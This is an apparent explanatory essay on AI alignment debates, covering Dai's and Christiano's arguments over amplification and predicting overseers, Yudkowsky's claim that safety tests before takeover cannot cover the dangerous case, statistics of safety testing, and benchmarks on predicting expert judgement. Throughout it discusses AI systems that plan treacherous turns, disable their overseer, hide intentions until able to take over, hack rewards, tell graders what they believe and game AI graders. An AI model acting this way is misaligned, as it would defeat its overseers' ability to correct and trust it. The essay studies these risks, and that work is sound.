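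Regret mainly measures how long the learner takes to catch up, but it can hide occasional failures. A learner that averages 0.80 in 963 episodes and scores 0 in the other 37 would have a slightly lower regret of 29.6. This may be acceptable if a score of 0 means a ruined dinner, but not if it means a fatal accident.

Christiano saw reinforcement learning as a hard case for safety because a learner can become good at gaining influence without using it in a way its owners would like. He chose it partly because it assumes little, since people who can build any kind of powerful AI can probably also build a good reinforcement learner. He made one optimistic assumption, that the learner tries to do well in each episode separately and doesn't give up reward in one to gain more in another.

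This version answers part of Dai's dilemma. The overseer actually evaluates some of the AI's actions, so the AI doesn't have to predict how a deliberation that nobody can run would end. It gets training data of the right kind, and the builders can watch its scores improve. To help the overseer judge well, Christiano's plan has one copy of the AI argue for the action being evaluated and another argue against it.

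### When a learner understands people badly

A reinforcement learner could still become powerful before it understands people. In *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, Christiano considered an AI that is very good at expanding its influence but can't communicate well or predict what people would approve of. He wasn't very worried, partly because people badly want AI that understands them, so developers would probably work on that ability alongside others.

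He also thought a crude understanding would be enough. If an AI knew only roughly what people like, and otherwise treated them as if they could magically tell whether something is true by thinking about it, it would have a reason to give them good arguments and honest explanations. An AI with almost no ability to reason about humans would be a problem, but he didn't think AI was heading that way.

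Christiano was less sure that an AI could justify its actions. A person can ride a bicycle well without being able to explain how they balance, and an AI might similarly make good plans that it can't explain. He said only evidence from real systems could settle this.

In the worst case he considered, people could not understand the best plan or the process that produced it, and no AI that was easier to understand could make the plan safe. People could then find out whether the plan was safe only by carrying it out. He thought this unlikely but had no compelling argument against it. If it happened, testing would fail for much the same reason Dai gave, even though the AI never had to predict a long deliberation.

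### The employee who can't recognise philosophy

Dai returned to the problem in a discussion of ALBA, a version of Christiano's plan for growing the overseer and the AI together. ALBA starts with an AI less capable than a human. Christiano said the AI doesn't need to be good at philosophy as long as it defers to human views about philosophy and roughly understands how people want to reflect and handle uncertainty in the meantime.

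Dai thought it would be very hard to train an AI to do even this, especially if the first AI is subhuman. Dai asked what percentage of people could manage it and guessed that the answer was probably zero. Christiano hoped that about as many people could use a working scheme as could learn to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Most users would leave the job to professional overseers.

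Christiano imagined an employee who is terrible at philosophy but thinks a hundred times faster than he does. He saw no reason the employee would fail to defer to him on philosophical questions. Dai asked how the employee would recognise a philosophical question. Most people don't realise that they should be uncertain about ethics or the nature of knowledge, and an AI might meet problems that nobody has yet identified as philosophical.

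Dai then described a case in which asking for help might not be enough. Your AI receives an offer to merge with a trading partner's AI. The terms look fair, but your AI isn't sure that you would consider them fair after careful thought. Every second you spend deciding weakens your bargaining position. Your AI also warns you not to read the other side's arguments, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might manipulate you.

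Christiano liked the example and said he hadn't thought about bargaining this way. He suggested people could prepare the AI by answering similar questions during training, when there is no rush. This would work if the AI could learn good enough answers. If it couldn't, he thought any other design would have trouble avoiding the time pressure too.

### Either dangerous or not useful

Dai gave a more detailed version of the objection in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), using "corrigibility" to mean, roughly, being helpful to users and keeping them in control. By then, Christiano planned to protect the overseer from manipulation by breaking tasks into very small pieces. Dai thought this would lose much of what people know. A skilled translator can see what a whole sentence means but may not be able to explain how, so a team whose members each see only one word would lack that knowledge.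 Similarly, people who each see a fragment of a request might miss what the user really wants. Dai expected the resulting AI to take instructions too literally and not notice when they were ambiguous.

A commenter called zhukeepa made a similar argument, writing that unless an AI starts as a copy of you, it will be "too dumb to understand you, or too smart to be trustworthy". One example was a friend who went on dates carrying slips of paper with clever replies, which he read from when he didn't know what to say. It is easy to tell him to stop using the slips, but much harder to explain what is wrong with them in a way that helps him avoid similar mistakes. An AI that learns about people from the outside might likewise avoid the dangerous actions it has been told about but not others like them.

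Dai agreed with the general concern and applied it to human-level AI. Dai argued that an AI whose mind starts out very different from a human's would need superhuman speed or intelligence to learn to model its user. Until then, it would be "either dangerous or not generally useful", even if it tried to help. By "dangerous", Dai meant much more dangerous than a typical human assistant. The AI would either have to refuse any request that required a good understanding of the user or make many more mistakes than a person.

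Christiano replied that understanding the user is only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is. He also doubted that a human-level AI would necessarily be worse at modelling people. He thought this would depend mostly on the model's capacity and how it was used, such as whether it had to make many predictions about people or physical systems.

He also thought an AI could recognise most dangerous decisions without understanding them fully. It may take great sophistication to judge whether a permanent treaty is wise, but almost anyone can see that signing one is a big decision and that they should ask first. Dai answered that an AI built this way might be very capable in some areas and surprisingly poor in others. Breaking tasks into pieces might work badly in one area and machine learning in another, and either weakness would be enough to cause a mistake.

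Dai then asked whether anything short of building such an AI could settle their disagreement, since clear results might need a lot of amplification. Christiano thought so. He hoped to see experiments that break complex tasks into simpler ones and show where the process stops being corrigible. Researchers could also test whether amplification produces models of the world that people can understand. If his approach succeeded, he expected any significant uncertainty to be resolved before powerful AI arrived, though he admitted a messier version might be very hard to judge in advance.

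These tests weaken the dilemma because researchers don't need an AI that predicts anyone perfectly to study whether breaking up a task loses important knowledge. But the tests can't show that an AI will reach correct conclusions in philosophy, which was Dai's main concern.

### Could a human-level AI solve the problem itself?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the comments under Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) that a human-level AI might help people develop the philosophical method Dai wanted, if it is safe enough to work with. Dai doubted that it would help much, because working out how to do philosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI will probably struggle too, while technology moves ahead quickly.

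Shah wasn't convinced that AI would widen the gap between philosophy and technology. He reasoned that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so AI might have more room to improve on them there than in technology. He called his intuitions about this extremely fragile and probably wrong.

Dai was still concerned in 2025, when *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* listed Christiano's amplification scheme among the ideas whose problems Dai had tried to explain, and called the problem of making AI good at philosophy "largely still illegible and hence neglected". One commenter wondered whether anyone could improve an AI's philosophy without making it more generally capable, since precise reasoning and noticing one's own confusion are useful for almost everything. If not, Dai's white-box plan would be harder to carry out safely. Dai has suggested using a pause in AI development to work on the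 problem.

Dai's demand for correct philosophy may be stronger than safety requires. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* rejects the idea that people need to build AIs with exactly the right motivations, which they would trust to rule the universe. A reply under *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* proposes dividing the work among several systems. One would do philosophical research without acting on it, another would use that research to plan on people's behalf, and others would only follow instructions. Testers could then study the first system's philosophy before anyone relied on it, although they would still need a way to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

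## The case that no test at a safe level covers the dangerous one

Dai's dilemma depends on weak AIs being too bad at their job to teach testers anything, but Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection applies even if weak AIs work well and testers learn a great deal from them. The one assumption that everyone's safety depends on could still go untested.

Yudkowsky put this to Christiano on Arbital in March 2016. Christiano wanted to turn most safety problems into ordinary learning problems. For example, people would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid such plans. How hard each behavior is to learn would then be an empirical question, but Yudkowsky (2016) worried that nobody could answer it "before the mission-critical stage". If simple systems showed faults, Christiano might expect greater predictive power to fix them, but even if he was right, the fix might come too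 late. If simple systems learned a concept perfectly, that might only be because the test problems were just like the training problems. The experiment wouldn't have tested whether a superintelligent AI could apply the concept to the very different problems it would face.

### A machine that obeys predicted orders

The two had already argued over a specific case in December 2015. They used the word "genie" for an AI that carries out people's orders and relies on people to choose the orders well. Christiano proposed converting a genie into a pseudo-genie. Like the pension fund's machine, a pseudo-genie rarely consults people and otherwise acts on the replies it predicts they would give.

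Because no predictor is always right, Christiano made a claim that allows for small errors. He said that if the person behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will cause a catastrophe only if the original genie would have caused one too, or if a prediction is obviously and badly wrong. He set aside the case where the AI makes bizarre predictions because it suspects it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the person.

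Yudkowsky (2015) replied that a mistake can be obvious to a person and still be reasonable for the AI to make. Suppose there are ten barrels, and the person can see inside them but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls, and the person is appalled. But the AI's prediction was reasonable, because Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for predicting from a run of identical results, gives a probability of 10/11 (91 per cent) that the tenth answer will also be "red".

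The barrels stand for values and philosophical views that a person's past answers don't reveal. A family might approve nine ways of cutting the cost of a grandmother's care and be horrified by the tenth, which would move her away from her husband. The pseudo-genie is therefore safe only if its predictions are accurate, not merely reasonable given past data. Yudkowsky thought most genies worth building couldn't meet this standard at the most critical moments, and he saw this as the reason to keep real people involved.

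Small omissions can also add up. Suppose a genie's plan goes through ten checks, and a person has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a flaw at each one. If the checks are independent, the person has only about a 3 per cent chance of missing the flaw every time (0.7¹⁰). A pseudo-genie that always acts on the person's most likely reply will predict "no objection" at all ten checks, so the flaw will always get through. Yudkowsky thought this exact case was unlikely, because people tend to miss the same things at every check.

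Yudkowsky was more worried about slow drift. Suppose a person would say something important about once in every hundred rounds of orders. A machine that predicts silence every time never receives that message, but it scores 99 per cent if testers mark each prediction separately, even if the message is "stop". Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that a good predictor would know by the hundredth round that the message was overdue. He replied that a predictor with gaps in its knowledge of people might not, and that there may be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million rounds.

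Christiano suggested a filter that picks out any instruction with at least a 1 per cent chance of provoking a vigorous objection. After nine red barrels, Laplace's rule gives a 9 per cent chance of a different answer, so the machine would consult the person about the tenth. But after 999 red barrels, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, and the filter would let the next one through. In the hundred-round case, every round carries about a 1 per cent chance of an objection, so the machine might have to consult the person constantly, which the pseudo-genie was supposed to avoid.

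Christiano also thought most errors would do only ordinary harm, since even a crude system should predict that people won't order their own deaths. Yudkowsky thought early systems might get even that wrong. With later systems, he worried more that a powerful search would find a fatal plan that the person would approve by mistake. The system would be correct to predict that approval, so testing its predictions wouldn't reveal the danger.

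### What a clean test supports

A test can fail to reveal a danger simply because the failure is rare. Suppose developers run an AI 1,000 times and it never does anything dangerous. If the AI fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set that chance to 5 per cent:

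(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The developers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were higher, they would have had less than a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of this limit.

A failure rate of 0.3 per cent allows about 30,000 failures in 10 million uses, and people may use a popular AI millions of times a day.

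| Independent runs without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this rate would produce in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 300,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | about 30,000 |
| 100,000 | about 0.003% | about 300 |
| 30 million | about 0.00001% | about 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero, but they assume that the runs are independent. If the 1,000 runs consist of 20 situations with 50 slightly different wordings of each, and the AI treats all the wordings alike, the developers have only 20 results and the limit rises to about 14 per cent.

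Testers can do better than random sampling by searching for the situations most likely to cause a failure. A long search that finds nothing is encouraging, but it gives a numerical limit only if the testers know how often their search finds faults that exist.

The limit also applies only to the model and the mix of situations that the developers tested. From a thousand safe drives in summer, we can estimate roughly how often a set of tyres skids in summer, but not how it will grip on ice. If the developers retrain the AI or give it new powers, the old limit no longer holds. Christiano accepted a similar point in a discussion with Dai about amplification. He wrote that a system that performs well on average during training could perform arbitrarily badly after its release, until its developers correct it. Developers generally can't make that correction after a catastrophe.

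### Before and After

Yudkowsky worries most about the change in situation when an AI becomes able to take over. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, call the two sides of this change Before and After. Before, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Developers need methods that work After, but they can only test them safely Before.

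The book's online supplement compares this to testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a good dictator by first making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave perfectly while the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, but that is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

An AI in Bob's position might plan a treacherous turn, but it could also pass the tests without planning anything. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, points out in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that a weak AI might never think about taking over, because such thoughts wouldn't help it get what it wants. They might become useful only once an AI is strong enough to succeed.

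Training can also produce a bad rule that looks the same as a good one in every test. In Skade's example in *What Values May an AI Learn?*, people reward an AI for honest answers, and it might learn to say either what it believes or what the people will think is true. Both rules lead to the same answer when the people know the truth, but the second earns more reward when they are mistaken, so training favours it. Testers can't tell the two rules apart using only questions they can answer correctly. The example uses a simplified design, and Skade thinks current language models are mostly nice partly because they start by learning from human reasoning.

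The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes", but in *Giving AIs safe motivations* he doesn't think it has to be hard in itself. You can be confident that your best friend wouldn't kill you, even if they have never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. An AI also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every one imaginable.

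Carlsmith thinks other difficulties make the problem much harder with advanced AI. Testers may misjudge what an AI is doing, or see that it is behaving badly and be unable to correct it. The AI may be working against them, and nobody fully understands how it works inside. Some situations would be safe to test in, but testers can't create them, such as a world in which someone has already cured cancer. Safe situations also become scarcer as AI improves, because a sufficiently persuasive AI might be dangerous even to talk to.

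### Schemes that must work on the first try

Yudkowsky also doubted that amplification, which trains a chain of increasingly capable AIs, could start safely. He expected training to produce a system that mostly does what its trainers want but has odd exceptions, which he called "squiggles". For example, a tiny change to a photograph can make an image classifier mistake a familiar object for something else. An AI with squiggles might pass them on when it trains its successor.

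He also thought the first AI in the chain would already have to be dangerously clever. A person with an IQ of 100, he argued, couldn't build a trustworthy person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years. He compared the plan to a country where voters elect representatives slightly smarter than themselves, who elect slightly smarter ones, and so on up to the government. Lengthening the chain doesn't help if the voters don't know how to keep one politician honest.

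Even if the method could work eventually, Yudkowsky didn't expect it to work on the first try, or after the six extra months of work he understood Christiano to be allowing. He pointed to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to spot the fakes. Researchers had struggled to make even these reliable, and a chain of AIs training other AIs is more complicated. Its errors could also accumulate. If each of twenty steps had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping the system safe, the chance that all twenty would do so is only about 36 per cent.

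Christiano replied that the AI wouldn't need to copy human judgement exactly, and could keep a very wide margin around any action that might do irreversible harm. When the AI met unfamiliar inputs, its developers could train it on those too. At each step, the amplified overseer would also search for inputs that would make the new AI behave badly. If each search had a 10 per cent chance of missing such an input, it would soon become very unlikely that repeated searches had all missed it.

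Repeating the search helps if the misses are independent. Dai suggested that an overseer might be good at finding faults in most AIs but blind to the fault in the one it was checking, in which case repetition wouldn't help. Christiano proposed training the overseer on the AI it was currently checking, so that a consistent miss would count as poor performance. But the trainers can penalise a miss only if they have another way to discover the fault. Christiano's reply therefore depends on showing that the overseer's job isn't too hard, which he acknowledged he still had to do.

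### Studying the dangerous failures early

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn how from earlier experiments and failures. He saw no reason for a drastic jump from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually increases. He thought the greater danger was that developers could sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time.

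In December 2022, Christiano discussed this with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. He said researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory before it became dangerous. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. He was less sure about an AI that plans a treacherous turn, but thought that if this became a real problem, there was a better than even chance that researchers could study it in advance too.

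He described an experiment that could reveal such a turn on a small scale. An AI can cheat to get a higher reward, but an overseer corrects it whenever it does. A clever enough AI could disable the overseer. Researchers would gradually make the AI more capable and watch what it did. If it behaved well at every level until it could disable the overseer, and then did so with no earlier failed attempts, they would have produced the failure that Yudkowsky fears in a setting where it could do no harm. They could then look for a way to prevent it.

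Alfour doubted that results like this would carry over to the real world. An AI that can take notes on the internet, for example, might start storing information outside its neural network, where tools for inspecting the network wouldn't find it. Christiano asked why such a change should happen only when AI became catastrophically dangerous. If it happened earlier, researchers could study it and choose safety methods that had no particular reason to fail when AI became that dangerous.

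This is a strong reply to the claim that the dangerous situation will differ in some unspecified way. It is a weaker reply to the claim that an AI will behave differently once it can take over, because that reason to change does arrive at the critical moment. Christiano's experiment imitates this change, but the test works only if a real AI treats the imitation like a real chance to take over. He also admitted that the experiment might reveal a problem nobody could fix quickly, that the deception might not appear in the laboratory, or that a solution might work only up to human level.

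### Whether gradual progress removes the single test

Others object to the idea of a single critical test. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that AI improves continuously and reaches human level at different skills at different times, with developers releasing many models along the way. He expects any tendency to act covertly to show up in increasingly serious accidents long before an AI could kill everyone. He accepts that people might still ignore the warnings, but then they would have "had many shots and missed them all". Clara Collier makes a similar argument in her review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine.

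Harms answered Collier by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Everything engineers have learned from earlier space missions would help them deflect it, but they would have only one chance. Similarly, an AI that tries to take over and fails may teach us a lot without giving us any experience of one that could succeed. Yudkowsky wrote under Barak's post that continuous progress doesn't remove the need for methods to carry over from Before to After. A commenter had earlier replied to him that Before and After might be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

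Gradual progress can also lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Another commenter imagined an AI whose estimate of its chances of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act once the estimate reaches 23 per cent. It behaves well for 22 days and then tries to take over. Its developers might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18. They would see the failure earlier, but would run an 18 per cent risk of losing control.

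Barak replied that this treats AI as a single agent that cares only about escaping. There would be many copies, and several companies would have models of similar ability, so some might act too soon and get caught. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, at least one almost certainly would. But copies of the same model may reason in the same way and all decide to wait. A third commenter described how research could be limited if AIs learn to hide their intentions reliably at one level of ability but can take over only at a much higher one. Researchers could then study only the AIs that are bad at hiding, and would have to hope that their methods also worked on the others.

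The disagreement is therefore more about whether an AI's bad intentions would show before it could carry them out than about whether progress is gradual. Even if they did, developers would have to succeed more than once. Carlsmith counts each later move into new dangerous situations as another try that has to work the first time. But he thinks an initial success would be meaningful evidence that the approach works, and would give developers a powerful, safe AI to help with the next try.

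## Whether an AI must predict its overseer accurately

Dai's dilemma assumes that Christiano's designs work only if the AI can accurately predict its overseer. How hard this is depends on which judgements the AI has to predict, because some are much easier to guess than others.

### Three predictions about one flat

Suppose Maria's mother has died, and Maria asks her AI to clear the flat before the buyers arrive on Friday.

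The AI has to recognise what Maria would find terrible, such as sending the family photographs to the tip or leaving the cat locked in the empty flat. Almost anyone could guess this without having met her.

The AI also has to predict ordinary ratings. A dealer offers £80 for the dining table, and a neighbour would like it for free. Maria could say at once which she prefers, but a stranger might easily guess wrong.

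Then the AI finds forty years of diaries revealing that Maria's father had a second family. Maria has never thought about whether to read them, burn them or show them to a half-brother she didn't know she had, so she has no opinion for the AI to guess. To work out what she would conclude after a year of reflection, the AI would have to predict whom she would talk to, what she would learn and how her feelings would change.

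The AI can clear the flat without making that last prediction if it sets the diaries aside and asks about them. This is a small example of Christiano's innocuous policy. The AI only has to recognise terrible outcomes and notice that it should ask about the diaries. An approval-directed agent also has to predict ordinary ratings, because it can't ask about every item. The question-answering design relies on judgements the overseer hasn't made, but the system only has to guess them as well as a person would.

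Dai wanted an AI that could eventually settle questions like the one about the diaries correctly by itself, so the hardest prediction is the important one. Yudkowsky's objection applies even to an AI that predicts perfectly, because Maria might approve a disastrous plan by mistake.

### Knowing when to ask

An AI can tolerate some wrong predictions about its overseer if it knows which ones are likely to be wrong. Christiano and Dai argued about this in their discussion of the superintelligent alien. Dai imagined a servant whose understanding of the alien keeps improving until it decides it can make better use of the alien's resources without consulting the alien. The servant is wrong about one fine point of the alien's values, and the result is a disaster.

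Christiano replied that an AI that is trying to get high ratings should hold back if it knows it might be mistaken. Maria can reward caution through her ratings, as in the bridge example. If she gives 0.98 for asking about the diaries, 1 for burning them when she wants them burnt, and 0 for burning them when she doesn't, an AI that is 95 per cent sure she wants them burnt will ask first, because burning them has an expected rating of only 0.95.

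Christiano thought the servant would take the risk anyway only if something else went wrong. The alien might not notice the catastrophe when rating the action, or might reject a good argument for caution. The servant might fail to see that argument. Or caution might really be worse than taking the risk, which he thought unlikely unless the catastrophe was very minor.

His reply works if the AI's confidence is well calibrated. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 90 per cent of the days for which they give a 90 per cent chance of rain. If Maria's AI is right 95 per cent of the time but believes it is right 99 per cent of the time, it burns the diaries. Dai's servant similarly overestimates how well it understands the alien.

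Dai also asked what would happen if competition with other people's AIs made caution a serious disadvantage. Christiano guessed that a cautious policy would take at most about 1 per cent more resources. But Dai meant keeping the AI at its current level of ability instead of making it superhuman, which could be a far greater disadvantage than asking a few extra questions.

### Predicting ordinary opinions

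AI developers already rely on predictions of ordinary ratings. A reward model is a neural network that learns to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, and developers use its scores in place of human ratings when they train a chatbot. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), reward models predicted the preferences of the people whose ratings they had learned from 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of new people 69.6 per cent of the time. The people in the first group agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so the reward models predicted one person's preference nearly as well as another person's preference would have.

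Predicting a particular individual takes more information. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The model matched about 69 per cent of the person's answers. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the model was about 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves.

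Other experiments have gone less well. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built models of individuals from their answers to earlier surveys and compared the models with the real people in 19 new studies. Across 164 measures, the average correlation between the two was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. All of these experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, but they suggest that an AI can judge the dining table fairly well if it has the right information about Maria.

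### Predicting experts

An expert's judgement of something new is harder to predict. AI agents that do safety research, for example, will have to tell promising projects from poor ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

The team began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have prompted them, and added some of their own. They kept 45 questions and used the same model to write three new proposals for each, or 135 in all.

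Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers considered each question. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Random choices would match about half the time.

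| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not bring the two pairs closer together overall, but it did make strong confidence a better sign that other researchers would agree. The team therefore kept only comparisons in which one researcher was still strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten comparisons, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166.

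This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. The team estimated that other researchers agreed with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time. To get this figure, they often had to compare one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

The 19 language models tested scored between about 41 and 60 per cent, and Anthropic's Fable 5 did best. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the probabilities the models gave by up to 25 percentage points. An AI that has to decide when to consult its overseer would need steadier probabilities than that.

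The comparison with humans may be a little unfair to the models. A commenter on *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers could talk to each other, while the models couldn't. One of the benchmark's creators agreed it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, though on a set of proposals that included many harder cases.

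The results support one part of Christiano's case. Agreement rose from 68 to 83 per cent when the strongly confident researcher scored two proposals for the same question at least two points apart. If large differences are easier to agree on than small ones, terrible outcomes should be easier to recognise than slightly worse ones. But the worst of these proposals would have wasted only a few months of someone's time, so the study did not test whether a model can recognise a catastrophe.

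### What 92 pairs can show

A model that guessed at random would get about 46 of the 92 pairs right, but luck could easily give it a few more or fewer. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.10

Any score between about 40 and 60 per cent is therefore compatible with guessing. Fable 5, the best of 19 models, is at the top of that range. A single guesser has about a 4 per cent chance of getting at least 55 pairs right, which is roughly Fable 5's score. If all 19 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would do this well is about one half. The true margin of error is wider than 10 points, because many of the pairs share a proposal.

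Two further results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it got 69 per cent right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That figure and its overall score imply that it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing.

In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on this. When the team removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points, which is only three of the 18 pairs.

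The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is more reliable than the gap between Fable 5 and a guesser, because a 17-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance, even in samples this small.

Baig and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on these pairs, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. This kind of judgement may therefore not improve automatically as models become more generally capable.

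A larger study would need about 200 independent pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a model that is right 60 per cent of the time from one that guesses. That should be practical, since *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,099 real research proposals and obtained expert judgements on 327 of them.

### Whether the AI has to start from nothing

Language models start with a general knowledge of people from human writing, so they don't have to build a model of the overseer from scratch, as Dai supposed an AI would. When Park and colleagues gave the model a few demographic facts, such as age, race and political views, instead of the interviews, it was still about 71 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. The two-hour interview raised this to 85 per cent.

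General knowledge was much less useful for judging research proposals. Baig and colleagues also showed the models examples of the researchers' past judgements, much as Christiano's predictor would learn from a log of its overseer's answers. The examples helped some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, including Claude Opus 5. The models' written explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a researcher liked. This is a mistake because a researcher may still reject a weak proposal that uses a technique they like.

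Dai's second premise, that modelling the overseer accurately requires superhuman ability, looks wrong for everyday opinions but remains plausible for judgements that depend on expertise or intuitions that people rarely write down. Even there, the researchers' 77 per cent is a human score, so an AI could match it without superhuman ability.

### Whether predicting a planner requires planning

Maria might spend months planning what to do about the diaries, deciding which relative to approach first and what to find out beforehand. In the mid-2010s, researchers at and around MIRI debated whether a machine could predict this kind of planning without being a capable planner itself.

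Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, described an argument she attributed to Nate Soares. Simulating Maria's brain in physical detail would take too much computing power, so a predictor would more likely work out what she wanted and then make its own plan for getting it. Chess players can predict an opponent's move in a similar way, by looking for the best move from the opponent's side of the board. The predictor would then have to be a planner, and its builders would need to understand planning before they could trust it.

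Another participant disagreed, arguing that an AI could learn an approximate model of people from data, and that it no more needs hand-made planning abilities to predict planners than it needs hand-made weather abilities to predict the weather. Taylor agreed that a machine might learn to plan without anyone understanding how, but thought running such a machine could be dangerous.

The danger depends on how long the person thinks. A machine might predict a one-minute judgement by recognising familiar patterns. To predict the result of two weeks' work on a hard problem, it would have to decide which lines of thought were worth following, as the person does. Taylor argued that a machine that could do this well would plan at least as competently as the person. By this reasoning, an AI would need little planning ability to predict Maria's opinion of the dining table, but a lot to predict her conclusion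 about the diaries.

Taylor was especially concerned about a machine that is good at planning but mediocre at working out what people want. It might predict people well throughout training and then occasionally produce an excellent plan for the wrong goal. Taylor thought a machine would be safe if it predicted people very accurately, but that fair accuracy might not be enough.

Christiano accepted much of the argument. He agreed that reducing the problem to building a good predictor of people doesn't necessarily make it simpler, since the predictor must itself reason about how to reach goals. But he didn't think researchers had to perfect the theory of rational planning first, because an AI that defers to people can start with a flawed method of making decisions and adopt a better one later.

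Today's models learn to plan during training, without programmers writing the method, so builders don't need a full theory of planning to produce a planner, though they may still need one to make it safe. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a weakness like the one that concerned Taylor. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often struggles to tell what the user wants, and is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement.

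The planning argument makes Dai's dilemma more serious for long deliberations. An AI that could predict them well would also be good at making its own plans, so testers would have to contain a more capable machine.

### Judgements that nobody has reached yet

Researchers can test a model's predictions of future judgements by hiding recent events from it. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six language models wrote research proposals from the scientific literature available in 2025, and the experimenters compared more than 90,000 of these proposals with papers the same research communities published in 2026.

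The models took up the communities' tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that people later pursued. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from an AI, rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap in expected success. The AI proposals whose ideas matched no human paper were rated lowest, so the models probably hadn't found good ideas that humans had missed.

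This is harder than choosing between two options, because it requires producing a good answer rather than recognising one. What a community publishes depends on funding and fashion as well as careful thought. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would predict one person's considered judgement.

No dataset records what a person concludes after the very long deliberation in Christiano's question-answering design, because nobody can carry it out. The deliberations that have been studied are far shorter. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

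More time might resolve only some of the researchers' disagreements. Baig and colleagues traced 32 per cent to misreadings, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, which a few more hours might clear up. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about how techniques or future AIs would behave, and experiments could settle some of those. But 21 per cent arose because researchers gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success, or combined these differently. People might still disagree about that after years of thought, in which case an AI would have to predict its own overseer's conclusions rather than those of experts in general.

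A longer version of the experiment would be feasible. Two researchers could each spend a full day on each of the 50 proposals, for a total of 100 person-days. Comparing their conclusions with the ten-minute scores would show how much a day of thought changes a person's judgement, and whether models predict the later judgement less accurately.

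## How far a weaker judge can oversee a stronger system

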